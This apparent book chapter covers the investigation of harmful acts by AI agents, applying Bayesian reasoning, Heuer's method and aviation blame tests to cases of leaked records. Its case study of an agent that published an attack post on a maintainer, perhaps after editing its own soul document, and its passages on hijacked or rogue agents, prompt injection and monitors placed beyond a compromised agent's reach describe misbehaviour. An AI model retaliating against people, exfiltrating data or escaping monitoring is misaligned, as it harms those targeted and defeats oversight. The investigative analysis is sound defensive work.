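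Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's state of mind largely to protect human freedom, because people might avoid lawful speech or conduct if an innocent mistake could bring punishment. Current AI programs have no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin would still take human users' intentions into account. For example, someone who writes a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, without caring whether they are true, would meet the legal test of actual malice.

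This is a sensible way to decide who should pay for harm, but it doesn't explain why the harm happened. A presumption that an agent intends every foreseeable consequence would make no distinction between an agent that deleted a database to free disk space and one that did so to hide an error, although the two need different repairs. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

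### Would a competent colleague have done the same?

Most employees whose agents cause harm will have made a mistake or done nothing wrong. The substitution test, which the aviation safety researcher Neil Johnston devised in 1995, can protect them. As Vietnam Airlines summarises it, investigators ask whether a different person, equally motivated, competent and qualified, could have made the same error. If so, blaming the individual will probably not prevent the next accident. The psychologist James Reason adopted the test in 1997, and investigators in aviation and health care now use it.

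In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) rejects a "no-blame" culture because a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage and reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment. Under a British Airways rule he cites, the airline would consider disciplining staff over a reported incident only if they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with their training and experience would have taken. Reports from flight crews more than tripled between 1990 and 1995.

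For the sales leak, an investigator could give ten salespeople a copy of the assistant with invented customer data and ask each to send a partner its quarterly figures. If seven write a request as vague as the employee's and approve the email without opening the attachment, the employee behaved much as their colleagues do. The company should then improve the approval screen or the training. The salespeople shouldn't know which step the investigator is studying, because anyone who has heard about the leak will check the attachment.

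If none of the ten makes the mistake, the employee may have been careless, badly trained or malicious, and the test can't show which. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, therefore also covers whether the instructions were understandable and whether the person had less training or experience than their peers. NHS Improvement's chart, used in Britain's National Health Service, then covers mitigating circumstances.

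A malicious employee can pass the substitution test by wording an instruction exactly as an honest colleague would. In the sequence Vietnam Airlines describes, investigators consider whether the person intended the act and its consequences before they apply the test. The same sequence makes sense for incidents involving agents. An employee who was secretly negotiating to sell the records shouldn't escape blame just because seven colleagues also write vague requests.

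Fair treatment also affects the evidence. An employee who expects to be fired for any leak has a reason to delete the session and say nothing, and investigators may then think the employee was hiding a crime when they were only afraid. Reason describes a US aviation scheme that waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the person reports them within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The scheme received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. A company could similarly choose not to discipline employees for a mistake with an agent if they promptly report the unintended action and preserve the transcript.

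## How should conflicting evidence be weighed?

The evidence about an agent's harmful act rarely all fits one explanation. In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that an AI agent has copied customer records to an employee's personal folder. The employee may have ordered the copy, since the folder is theirs. But the session transcript contains no request for it, and when investigators re-run the agent, it copies the records only when its backup location is set incorrectly. Investigators might spend a week looking for a motive if they start with the folder, or correct the setting and close the case the same afternoon if they start with the re-runs.

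### Heuer's table of competing hypotheses

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed an eight-step method for weighing alternative explanations, which he describes in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The steps also leave an audit trail of what the analyst considered. The analyst lists the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Working along the rows forces the analyst to consider each finding under every explanation, instead of collecting support for a favourite.

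| Finding | Employee ordered it | Rogue agent | Hijacked agent | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee owns the folder | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The transcript contains no request | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Re-runs copy the records only under the faulty setting | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) explains that only the negative ratings count towards the total. The explanation with the least inconsistency ranks first, and here that is the misconfiguration. The analyst also removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, checks whether the ranking depends on a few items, and lists future observations that could change the ranking.

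Ignoring the positive ratings resembles a rule from the philosophy of science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Mandel and colleagues object that analysts usually have to explain particular events, and a single finding can rarely disprove such an explanation. Heuer's scoring ranks an explanation with strong support from four findings and one strong contradiction below an explanation with almost no support and one mild contradiction. The method also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with. It doesn't define "consistent" either, so one analyst may rate how probable the evidence is given an explanation, while another rates how probable the explanation is given the evidence.

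The scoring rule can hide a difference between two theories in the example. If the employee could have edited the transcript, the missing request no longer counts against the theory that they gave the order, and its rating might rise from −1 to 2. The employee and misconfiguration theories then tie at zero, even though the re-runs still fit the misconfiguration theory much better.

### Does the table improve judgement?

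Experiments have not supported the claim in Heuer's chapter that the procedure is "surprisingly effective" and proven. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the method, after training, or to work however they liked. The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They then judged which tribe a captured man belonged to, using 12 characteristics such as his age and language. The researchers calculated that the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

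The analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which characteristics were informative (an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the others), but their probabilities were no more accurate.

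Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment. Only 3 of the 25 who used the method took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the other 25. About a third of each group chose the right tribe. Only five of the trained analysts counted just the inconsistent evidence, as instructed, so the experiment shows how the method performs after half a day's training, not how it would perform if analysts applied it exactly.

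Real evidence is usually vaguer than percentages about tribes. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence in words such as "likely", along with claims from informants of varying reliability. The method still did not make their probabilities more coherent. Its users also tended to rate evidence that favoured neither explanation as favouring one of them.

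A simple correction to the analysts' answers worked better. When the probabilities added up to more than 100%, Mandel and colleagues adjusted them to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut the original error by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so part of the gain comes from removing extreme guesses. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only for real analysts.

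Investigators can therefore use Heuer's table to lay out the evidence and find the items that distinguish between the explanations, but they need a different way to combine those items. It is also worth having two or three people make the judgements separately.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, teaches that forensic examiners do not determine the cause of an event. They observe its results and can show how well the evidence fits when they consider different causes. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

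likelihood ratio = P(evidence | explanation 1) / P(evidence | explanation 2)

Suppose investigators estimate a probability of 0.6 that an employee who ordered the copy would have sent it to their own folder rather than somewhere else, such as a memory stick or a private account. They estimate a probability of only 0.3 that a misconfigured backup location would have sent the copy to this employee's folder, since it could have gone to many other places. The folder therefore favours the employee's involvement over a misconfiguration by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2.

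This doesn't mean that the employee is twice as likely to be responsible, or that there is a 60% chance that they are. Those conclusions also depend on how probable each explanation was before anyone looked at the folder. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If a misconfiguration was initially twice as probable as an order, the folder makes them equally probable. With more than two explanations, investigators multiply each explanation's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) by the probability of each finding under that explanation. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products to get that explanation's posterior probability.

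| | Employee ordered it | Rogue agent | Hijacked agent | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The employee owns the folder | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| The transcript contains no request | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Re-runs copy the records only under the faulty setting | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 | 0.0864 |
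| Posterior probability | 7% | 4% | 2% | 87% |

The values for the folder are low for the rogue agent, which had no obvious reason to choose that folder, and for the hijacked agent, because an outsider would want the records somewhere within reach. The values for the transcript are based on the assumption that if someone had ordered the agent to act, the transcript would usually contain the request. No value in the last row of likelihoods is zero, because the backup location could have been wrong on the same day for unrelated reasons. The value is slightly higher for the employee, who might have changed the setting as cover.

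After the folder alone, a malicious employee and a misconfiguration are equally probable, at 44% each. The transcript then lowers the probability of a malicious employee to 15%, and the re-runs lower it to 7%. Before any of these findings, a misconfiguration was twice as probable as a malicious employee. The folder, transcript and re-runs multiply that ratio by 0.5, 4.5 and about 2.7, a combined factor of 6, so a misconfiguration ends up twelve times as probable.

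### Records that the suspect could alter

The missing request is the strongest evidence in the employee's favor, so the result depends on who could edit the transcript. A guilty employee with access to the file would probably have deleted the request. If investigators raise the probability of a missing request given a guilty employee from 0.2 to 0.8 to account for this, the posterior probability that the employee is responsible rises to about 24%, and the probability of misconfiguration falls to 72%.

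Investigators can use a value between the two. If a guilty employee was as likely as not to have had that access, the probability of a missing request is 0.5, midway between them, and the probability that the employee is guilty comes to about 16%. Getting the model provider's copy would be better still, because the employee couldn't edit it. If that copy contains no request either, the original value of 0.2 is reasonable again.

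Casey's certainty scale for digital evidence is a more general way to grade records. It runs from C0, for evidence that contradicts known facts, to C6, for evidence that is tamper-proof and beyond question. The grades between depend mainly on whether the records are protected against tampering and whether independent sources agree. A single unprotected record is C2 (somewhat uncertain). Several independent records that agree are C4 (probable), even if none is protected. If they are also protected, they are C5 (almost certain) rather than C6, because small doubts may remain, such as about clock errors.

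On this scale, the company's own copy of the transcript is C2, and agreement with the provider's copy could raise it to C4. But the grade applies to the record, not to an explanation of the incident, since even a tamper-proof log can fit all four explanations. Investigators can use the grade when they estimate how likely an explanation is, but not as a substitute for that estimate.

### Bayesian networks in digital cases

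Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the findings are independent once the explanation is fixed. Related findings break this assumption. For example, an employee who deleted a request from the transcript would probably also have deleted it from the chat window. A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram. Each node is an explanation, an event or a trace, and an arrow from one node to another shows that the second node's probability depends on the first. When an investigator enters a finding, software updates the probabilities of all the connected nodes.

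Kwan, Chow and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks*, applied this to a criminal case in which a man had shared a pirated film through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Their main hypothesis was that his computer had been the first source of the film. They divided it into five steps, such as copying the film from a disc and creating the small file that other users need to find it, and each step was expected to leave its own traces. To estimate how often those traces appear, they surveyed 31 police and customs staff in Hong Kong. They initially gave the main hypothesis equal probabilities of being true, false or uncertain.

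The network gave a 92.54% probability that the computer was the first source when every trace was present. Press reports of the trial suggested that two traces were missing, which lowered the probability to 92.27% (the paper's abstract gives 92.7%). Kwan and colleagues took the result as confirmation of the guilty verdict.

Such a small change shows how little the final figure depended on those traces. Kwan and colleagues had assumed that each step would be true with probability 0.6 if the main hypothesis was true, and 0.35 if it was false. Even if investigators were certain of all five steps, the main hypothesis could reach only

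0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.35⁵ + 0.05⁵) ≈ 94%

where 0.05 is the corresponding value for the uncertain state. The published result is therefore close to the highest that the network allowed. With 0.8 and 0.15 instead of 0.6 and 0.35, the maximum would have been above 99.9%. The survey covered the traces, while the researchers appear to have chosen the values for the steps themselves. Agreement with one guilty verdict is also a weak test, because a network that always favoured guilt would have passed it.

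The BitTorrent network also concerned a computer and not the person using it. In *Follow the trace*, Vink (2025) built a network for the harder question about the person, using a fictional case in which the suspect raises the Trojan horse defence. Police find 450 illegal files on Mr X's computer, and he says someone with remote access put them there. A remote access program is installed, but no log shows that anyone used it that day. An online payment was also made from Mr X's bank account during the hour in which the files arrived.

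Vink assumed that Mr X would have been doing ordinary things on the computer around that time with probability 0.9 if he downloaded the files, but only 0.05 if a stranger did. If investigators could establish that he was, the likelihood ratio would be 18. The location of the files is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of only 1.8. Vink thought that Mr X would have copied them to his home directory with probability 0.9 and a stranger with probability 0.5, since a stranger might want the police to find them there.

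These numbers are an expert's judgement, and Vink advises against reusing them in other cases. But because they are written down, a defence lawyer can dispute the 0.05 and see how much the result changes, which is impossible if the expert only says the evidence is "consistent with" guilt. Vink also gives both explanations a prior probability of 0.5, so that the likelihood ratio can be read directly from the network's output. Setting realistic priors is usually not the forensic expert's job. If a workplace investigation never reaches court, the investigators have to set them, and they should report them separately from the likelihoods.

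Probability can also help plan an investigation. According to Tse, Chow and Kwan, Richard Overill and Jantje Silomon proposed "digital metaforensics", which includes a preliminary stage that ranks evidence by its probable strength. Other work with Overill used Bayesian networks to decide whether an investigation was worth undertaking. In the folder case, reading the transcript takes minutes and could change the odds between the employee and the misconfiguration by a factor of 4.5. Re-running the agent might take days and could change them by a factor of only 2.7, so investigators should read the transcript first.

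In *Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Networks Used in Forensic Investigations*, Kwan, Overill and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the chosen numbers. The conclusions of a network for another case, known as the Yahoo! case, stayed stable when they slightly changed the likelihoods. The folder example is also stable under small changes, since raising the 0.2 to 0.25 moves the employee's probability only from 7% to 9%. But discovering that the employee had access to the transcript would justify raising the 0.2 to 0.8, and testing small changes would not show the effect of such a large one.

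### How the calculation can mislead

Nobody knows how often copied records result from a disloyal employee, a rogue agent, a hijack or a wrong setting. Court cases are a poor guide because honest mistakes seldom reach a court, and the agents change every few months. Investigators can still check how much their conclusion depends on the starting odds. The three findings favour the misconfiguration over the employee by a factor of 6, so the two explanations would end up equally probable only if an order from the employee had been six times as probable beforehand. Few investigators would suspect the employee that strongly without other evidence. If the employee could edit the transcript, however, the factor falls to 1.5, and a modest disagreement about the starting odds could reverse the ranking.

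Counting the same evidence twice makes a conclusion look firmer than it is. Suppose two colleagues each write a report on the same set of re-runs, and the investigator enters both. The probability of the misconfiguration then rises from 87% to almost 96%, although the second report adds no new evidence. The error is harder to notice when two sets of re-runs use the same wrongly rebuilt copy of the agent, or when three logs all take the folder's owner from one user directory. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Investigators should therefore trace each finding back to its source and enter findings from the same source as one.

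A missing explanation is harder to notice, because Bayes' rule divides the whole probability among the explanations on the list. The table above has no column for an accident, so no evidence could raise its probability above zero. But the employee might, for example, have asked the agent to back up a project, and the agent might have misread which files belonged to the project. Suppose an accident has a prior probability of 0.20, the priors of the other four explanations shrink in proportion, and the findings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 if there was an accident. The final probability of an accident is then 21%, and that of a misconfiguration falls to 69%.

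If even the best-fitting explanation on the list gives the findings a low probability, such as one in ten thousand, the true cause may be missing from the list. But a large set of detailed findings is improbable under any explanation, even the correct one, so a low probability is a reason to look again and not proof that something is missing.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. An employee who deliberately changed the backup location, knowing that the agent would then copy the records, fits two columns. In re-runs with the faulty setting, the agent would copy the records just as it would after an innocent mistake, and the transcript would contain no request. Investigators could add this combination as a fifth column. A record of who changed the setting and when is the evidence most likely to distinguish it from an innocent mistake.

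### How much certainty does an action need?

A probability alone doesn't tell a company what to do. Let *p* be the probability that an action is warranted, *A* the cost of acting wrongly, and *N* the cost of wrongly not acting. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*, because it makes a mistake only if the action wasn't warranted. If it doesn't act, its expected cost is *p* × *N*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

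(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *N*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *N*)

The threshold is therefore the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of the two costs. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. With invented costs, the folder case might look like this:

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's access token | 1 | 99 | 1% |
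| Correct the backup location | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Accuse the employee | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Suspending the token unnecessarily would delay some of the company's work, but someone can restore access within minutes. Leaving it active could let an attacker copy the rest of the database. The 2% probability of a hijack would be above the threshold even if a hijack were the only reason to suspend the token. The case for suspension is much stronger because the copying could continue under any of the four explanations.

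A person can lose their job and reputation over a false accusation, and a later apology won't fully repair that. Delaying a justified accusation usually does less harm once the company has cut off the access. The probability that the employee was responsible is 7%, or 24% if they could edit the transcript, both far below 90%. The setting is at least 72% likely to be the cause, so the company should correct it in either case, after saving a copy of the faulty version for further tests.

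The doubt about the transcript therefore changes none of the three decisions. Asking the provider for its copy is still worthwhile, because it could contain a deleted order that would bring the employee above the threshold. More evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. Another 50 re-runs might raise the probability of misconfiguration from 87% to 93%, but the company would correct the setting anyway.

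The formula treats all harm as if it fell on one party. A manager who counts only the company's losses will set *A* too low for an accusation, because the employee bears most of the harm if it is false. The harm also depends on how the company acts. Asking the employee privately what happened does much less damage than suspending them in front of colleagues, so it requires much less certainty. Their answer may also be new evidence.

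### Was the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh acting alone?

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw. A post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog. Nobody knew who operated the agent, and the public argued over whether a person had ordered the attack.

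In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described two possibilities without saying how likely each was. A person might have told the agent to retaliate, directly or in its "soul" document, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or the agent might have decided to retaliate by itself, perhaps after editing that document, which OpenClaw agents can do. Shambaugh's next post added a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but said it was still unclear whether its operator had directed the attack.

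Both statements can be true because a likelihood ratio compares two specific explanations. The timing is strong evidence against a human impostor, since a person pretending to be an agent could hardly have kept up that pace for 59 hours. But the likelihood ratio is close to 1 between an agent that had been ordered to attack and one that hadn't, because either would have kept working through the night.

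The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, and had not ordered the attack or read the post beforehand. After the agent reported negative reactions, they told it only that "you should act more professional". They had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

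Shambaugh then put numbers on the explanations, in a post that appears in full in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026):

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Continuous activity, research too fast for a person, a later apology, no further attacks, the operator's account |
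| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | An anonymous operator, no private logs, the ability to send the agent messages throughout, a six-day wait before coming forward |
| A person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, reports of people posing as bots elsewhere |

Shambaugh's 75% already counts the operator's statement as evidence, so the statement doesn't independently confirm it. The statement should probably count for little, since an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. If it had doubled the odds of autonomous action against the other two explanations, Shambaugh's figures without it would have been about 60% for autonomous action and 32% and 8% for the others.

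The operator's statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission if taken literally. The sentence comes between the operator's denials of ordering the attack and of reviewing the post, and the word "not" is probably missing.

The operator published the agent's soul document, and the agent posted a copy that matched except for its missing last lines. These may not be independent sources, because the operator had shown that they could upload posts to the agent's blog and so could have supplied both. The contrast in writing style is more independent evidence. The attack was in typical AI prose with straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes. That is evidence that a model wrote the attack, though an operator could still have ordered it.

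For the 5% explanation, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. This appears to be Li's study of posting times, whose error rate is unknown. The study also covers a different site with different incentives, so its estimate is a poor base rate for an agent that submits code.

An agent can act autonomously, in Shambaugh's sense, without being rogue in the strict sense. The soul document called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to push back and not to let people "bully or intimidate" it. If the operator wrote those lines, the attack was a fairly predictable result of the configuration, even if nobody intended it. If the agent added them itself, the case is closer to a rogue agent, although OpenClaw's default document had invited it to make such edits. Shambaugh thought the truth was probably somewhere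 between these and did not divide the 75% between them. The spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human author, but the operator didn't know when two of the most combative instructions had appeared. A dated history of the file could settle who wrote them, and the agent's session transcript could show whether an order came before the attack.

Shambaugh argued that it mattered little whether a person had directed the agent, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. But he required more certainty for some actions than for others. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, which made sense under either main explanation, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. He had also found clues to the operator's location and background, but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

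## Who carries the risk while the cause is unknown?

Weighing the evidence can take weeks, but the company has to decide within minutes whether the sales assistant and the employee can keep working. Many security products help with that decision by calculating a risk score, a number or level that rises when an account's activity looks suspicious. The software calculates the score before anyone has investigated, so the score can't reflect the cause, but the software still has to assign it to the agent, the employee or both.

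Microsoft now scores agents in two products and has documented its scoring in some detail. Purview Insider Risk Management covers what people and agents do with data, and Entra ID Protection covers how accounts sign in and what they try to reach.

### What raises an agent's score

In December 2025, Microsoft began a preview that extended Purview's scoring of employees to agents, according to its *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025). The Risky Agents policy applied automatically to agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. It raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds.

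A second policy, Risky AI usage, can also cover agents. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* explains that a trigger event, such as data leaving the company, starts the scoring. The software then compares the agent's activity with indicators the company has selected. The policy can detect prompt injection attacks on the agent and sensitive information in its prompts or answers. In the sales example, the email to the partner would be the trigger, and a planted instruction in the partner's message might raise the score if the software detected it.

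The result depends heavily on the company's own choices. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, all of Purview's global indicators are off by default, and administrators can change the thresholds, which changes the scores. Two companies could therefore score the same export differently. Coverage also varies. The 2025 notice describes an automatic policy, but the guide to agent-specific controls tells administrators to add agents to policies explicitly. An investigator should check that a policy covered the assistant before treating the absence of alerts as evidence in the assistant's favour.

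Entra works out a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections, one of which simply records an administrator's decision that the agent is compromised. It associates the other five mainly with attackers, but each could have a different cause:

| Detection | Microsoft's suggested reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches for unfamiliar resources | An attacker wants sensitive data | The employee gave it a new task |
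| Its sign-ins suddenly increase | An attacker is using automation | A tool fault makes it retry |
| It tries to reach something it has no permission for | An attacker is replaying its token | Someone removed a permission by mistake |
| It signs in on behalf of a risky user | An attacker has the user's credentials | The user is a malicious insider |
| Its activity matches a known attack pattern | An attack | An authorised security test |

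Comparing an agent's behavior with its baseline can miss a misconfiguration that was there from the start. If the sales assistant has had access to the whole customer table since its first day and has exported it every Friday, the exports will look normal, and a legitimate new task would look more suspicious.

All six detections are "offline", meaning the software calculates them after the event. The sales assistant took 25 seconds to go from searching the inbox to sending the records, so a score calculated afterwards could prevent only a second leak. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* says that acting on the detections can block agents "before they can complete an attack", which may be true of a slow intrusion.

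### What an agent loses as its score rises

Entra scores agents as low, medium or high. Microsoft supplies a policy that blocks agents with a high score, and a company can also block those with a medium score.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a more gradual system. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented the new controls as a way to contain agent risk and adapt protection continuously. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes the score behind them, called Dynamic Agent Risk. It combines signals from Microsoft's identity, cloud and network tools and from employees' computers. It climbs when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As it climbs, the agent loses abilities in stages:

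| Restriction | Effect on the sales assistant |
|---|---|
| It can read but not change anything | It probably couldn't email the file, but it could still read all 4,000 records |
| High-impact actions wait for a person's approval | The email waits until someone approves it |
| The software isolates or stops the agent | The assistant can leak nothing more |

Gradual restriction makes sense when the cause is unknown, since a mild, reversible measure needs less certainty than a severe one. But read-only access protects much better against deleted databases than against leaks, where reading the data is part of the harm. The second stage, approval, adds only a record of the decision if the employee who ordered the leak is also the one who approves it. Stopping the assistant wouldn't stop a thief who has the employee's password and doesn't need the assistant.

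A related feature gives an agent only the access that one task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for. The limit on authority would have prevented the firewall log deletion in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, because the insider had no right to delete the logs. It wouldn't stop an employee who is allowed to read the whole customer table from having an agent copy the table.

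### Whose record does the export go on?

Who carries the risk depends mostly on whether the employee and the assistant share a login. If they do, the export counts against the employee, even if the assistant did it unasked. An export made under the assistant's own identity counts against the assistant, even if the employee ordered it.

Microsoft also has a third kind of account, the agent user, which gives an agent human-like access to mailboxes, calendars and documents. A policy that blocks risky agent identities doesn't cover agent users, so Microsoft tells companies to create a parallel one. Agent identities and agent users appear in different sign-in logs, and an investigator who searches only one log could miss the agent.

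The software can flag an agent as risky because it signs in on behalf of a risky user, as the fourth detection in the table of signals shows. This is reasonable, because anyone who steals an employee's password may also gain control of the employee's agent. But one event can then count twice. If the agent's unusual activity under the employee's login causes the software to flag the employee, the agent's next sign-in is on behalf of a risky user, so the software flags the agent as well. An analyst then sees two risky accounts that appear to confirm each other, although both flags come from the same activity.

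"High risk" also means different things in different products. In Entra, a high-risk detection on a user account means Microsoft is highly confident that someone has compromised the account. Purview looks for risks that Microsoft describes as "malicious or inadvertent", so either a thief or a careless employee could get a high score there.

Analysts have few ways to record what they find. In Entra's report they can confirm that an agent is compromised, mark it safe, dismiss the risk or disable the agent. None of these options lets them record that the user ordered the act, a setting was wrong or the agent acted without being asked. They would probably record a rogue agent as compromised, although nobody had attacked it. Wrongly marking an agent as safe could do more damage, because the software is then meant to avoid flagging similar activity.

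### Microsoft's four layers of intent

A score that measures drift from what people intended needs an account of what they intended. Three Microsoft employees had proposed one seven months earlier. Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, distinguish four layers, which resemble Forrester's checklist but come with an order of priority. Their example of a travel assistant, slightly extended here, shows how the layers can conflict:

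| Priority | Layer | What it covers | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisation | Policy, security and law | Don't collect personal data without need |
| 2 | Role | The agent's job in this organisation | Plan trips to France, make no bookings, and refer trips to several countries to a person |
| 3 | Developer | What the maker designed the agent to do | Recommend destinations and plan itineraries |
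| 4 | User | What the person wants done | Plan a trip through France and Italy and book the hotels |

The developer's design allows an itinerary for both countries, but the role doesn't allow the Italian half or the bookings. The role outranks both the design and the customer's wishes, so the assistant should refuse or pass the customer to a person. If a request is allowed but unclear, Copty and colleagues want the agent to ask before it acts. If the sales assistant had asked which figures the employee meant, the answer would probably have cleared up any honest misunderstanding.

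### What a mismatch can establish

Investigators can use the layers to describe a harmful act precisely, but usually not to explain it. Sending 4,000 customer records to an outsider breaks the sales company's policy whether the cause was an order, a rogue agent, a hijack, a wrong setting or an accident. Investigators therefore can't tell which of the five it was just from knowing that the act went against the organisation's intent.

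The user's layer is more informative. A disloyal employee wanted the export, while in the other cases the employee presumably did not. But Copty and colleagues acknowledge that software typically infers what the user wants from the request and its context. An employee planning a theft can choose the wording of the request and much of the context. Even when the agent's action clearly conflicts with the user's intent, that does not prove the agent had a harmful purpose, since it may have misread the request.

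The layers can also conflict. Suppose the employee orders the assistant to send the records to a competitor. Obeying would depart from what the organisation intended, and refusing would depart from what the employee intended. A score that rises with either kind of drift would penalise the assistant in both cases, unless the software also applies the order of priority and treats the refusal as correct. Even then, an assistant that obeys gets the higher score, although the employee chose the act.

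Flagged behaviour can also be mostly harmless, because harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents, and five of them do something harmful in a month. The software flags four of those five, along with 1% of the rest, or about 50 agents. Only 4 of the 54 flagged agents, or about 7%, have done harm, and the company still doesn't know why those four did it.

With the invented numbers above, blocking every flagged agent would interrupt 50 harmless ones. That is a reason for caution when PowerDMARC, an email security company, writes that a well-targeted policy leaves "healthy agents untouched", and Microsoft's own guide says that legitimate agents are unaffected. The guide also gives better, practical advice, telling administrators to run the policy in report-only mode first to see which agents it would have blocked.

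Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, seems to recognise that spotting a departure is different from explaining it. According to Riley, she wrote that future controls should explain why an agent acts.

### Should companies treat models as insiders?

Microsoft's chief executive explained the reasoning behind the new controls nine days before their release, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can attribute a model's behaviour to specific training data or to its numerical weights. Companies should therefore handle models as they handle powerful employees, with identities, limited privileges, logs and a way to contain any damage. He recommends this "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor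 with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

Several of his proposals would help investigators directly. He says every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and a company should be able to reproduce how an outcome came about without relying on the model's own account. No single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it, and the controls on what a model can access should be outside the model. Microsoft's new sandbox, an isolated space for running an agent, likewise keeps its monitoring on the outside, where a compromised agent can't switch it off.

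Investigators can use removal tests to trace an export to a planted email without explaining anything about the model's training. Nadella therefore overstates the problem of attribution if he means that nobody can find the cause of an agent's act. But he is largely right when the question is why one model obeys such an email and another ignores it, which removal tests can't explain.

He also warns against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. His company's October release comes close to this. It includes Guardian Agents, which investigate when another agent's risk score shifts and can contain that agent on their own, although people still control the policy and approval rules. If a Guardian Agent misjudges the sales assistant, the investigator has to explain the Guardian Agent's decision as well as the assistant's.

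The opposing view is that the problem is the access agents are given. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, argues that companies are repeating the mistakes they made with cloud services and software interfaces, when they gave out broad credentials with weak checks.

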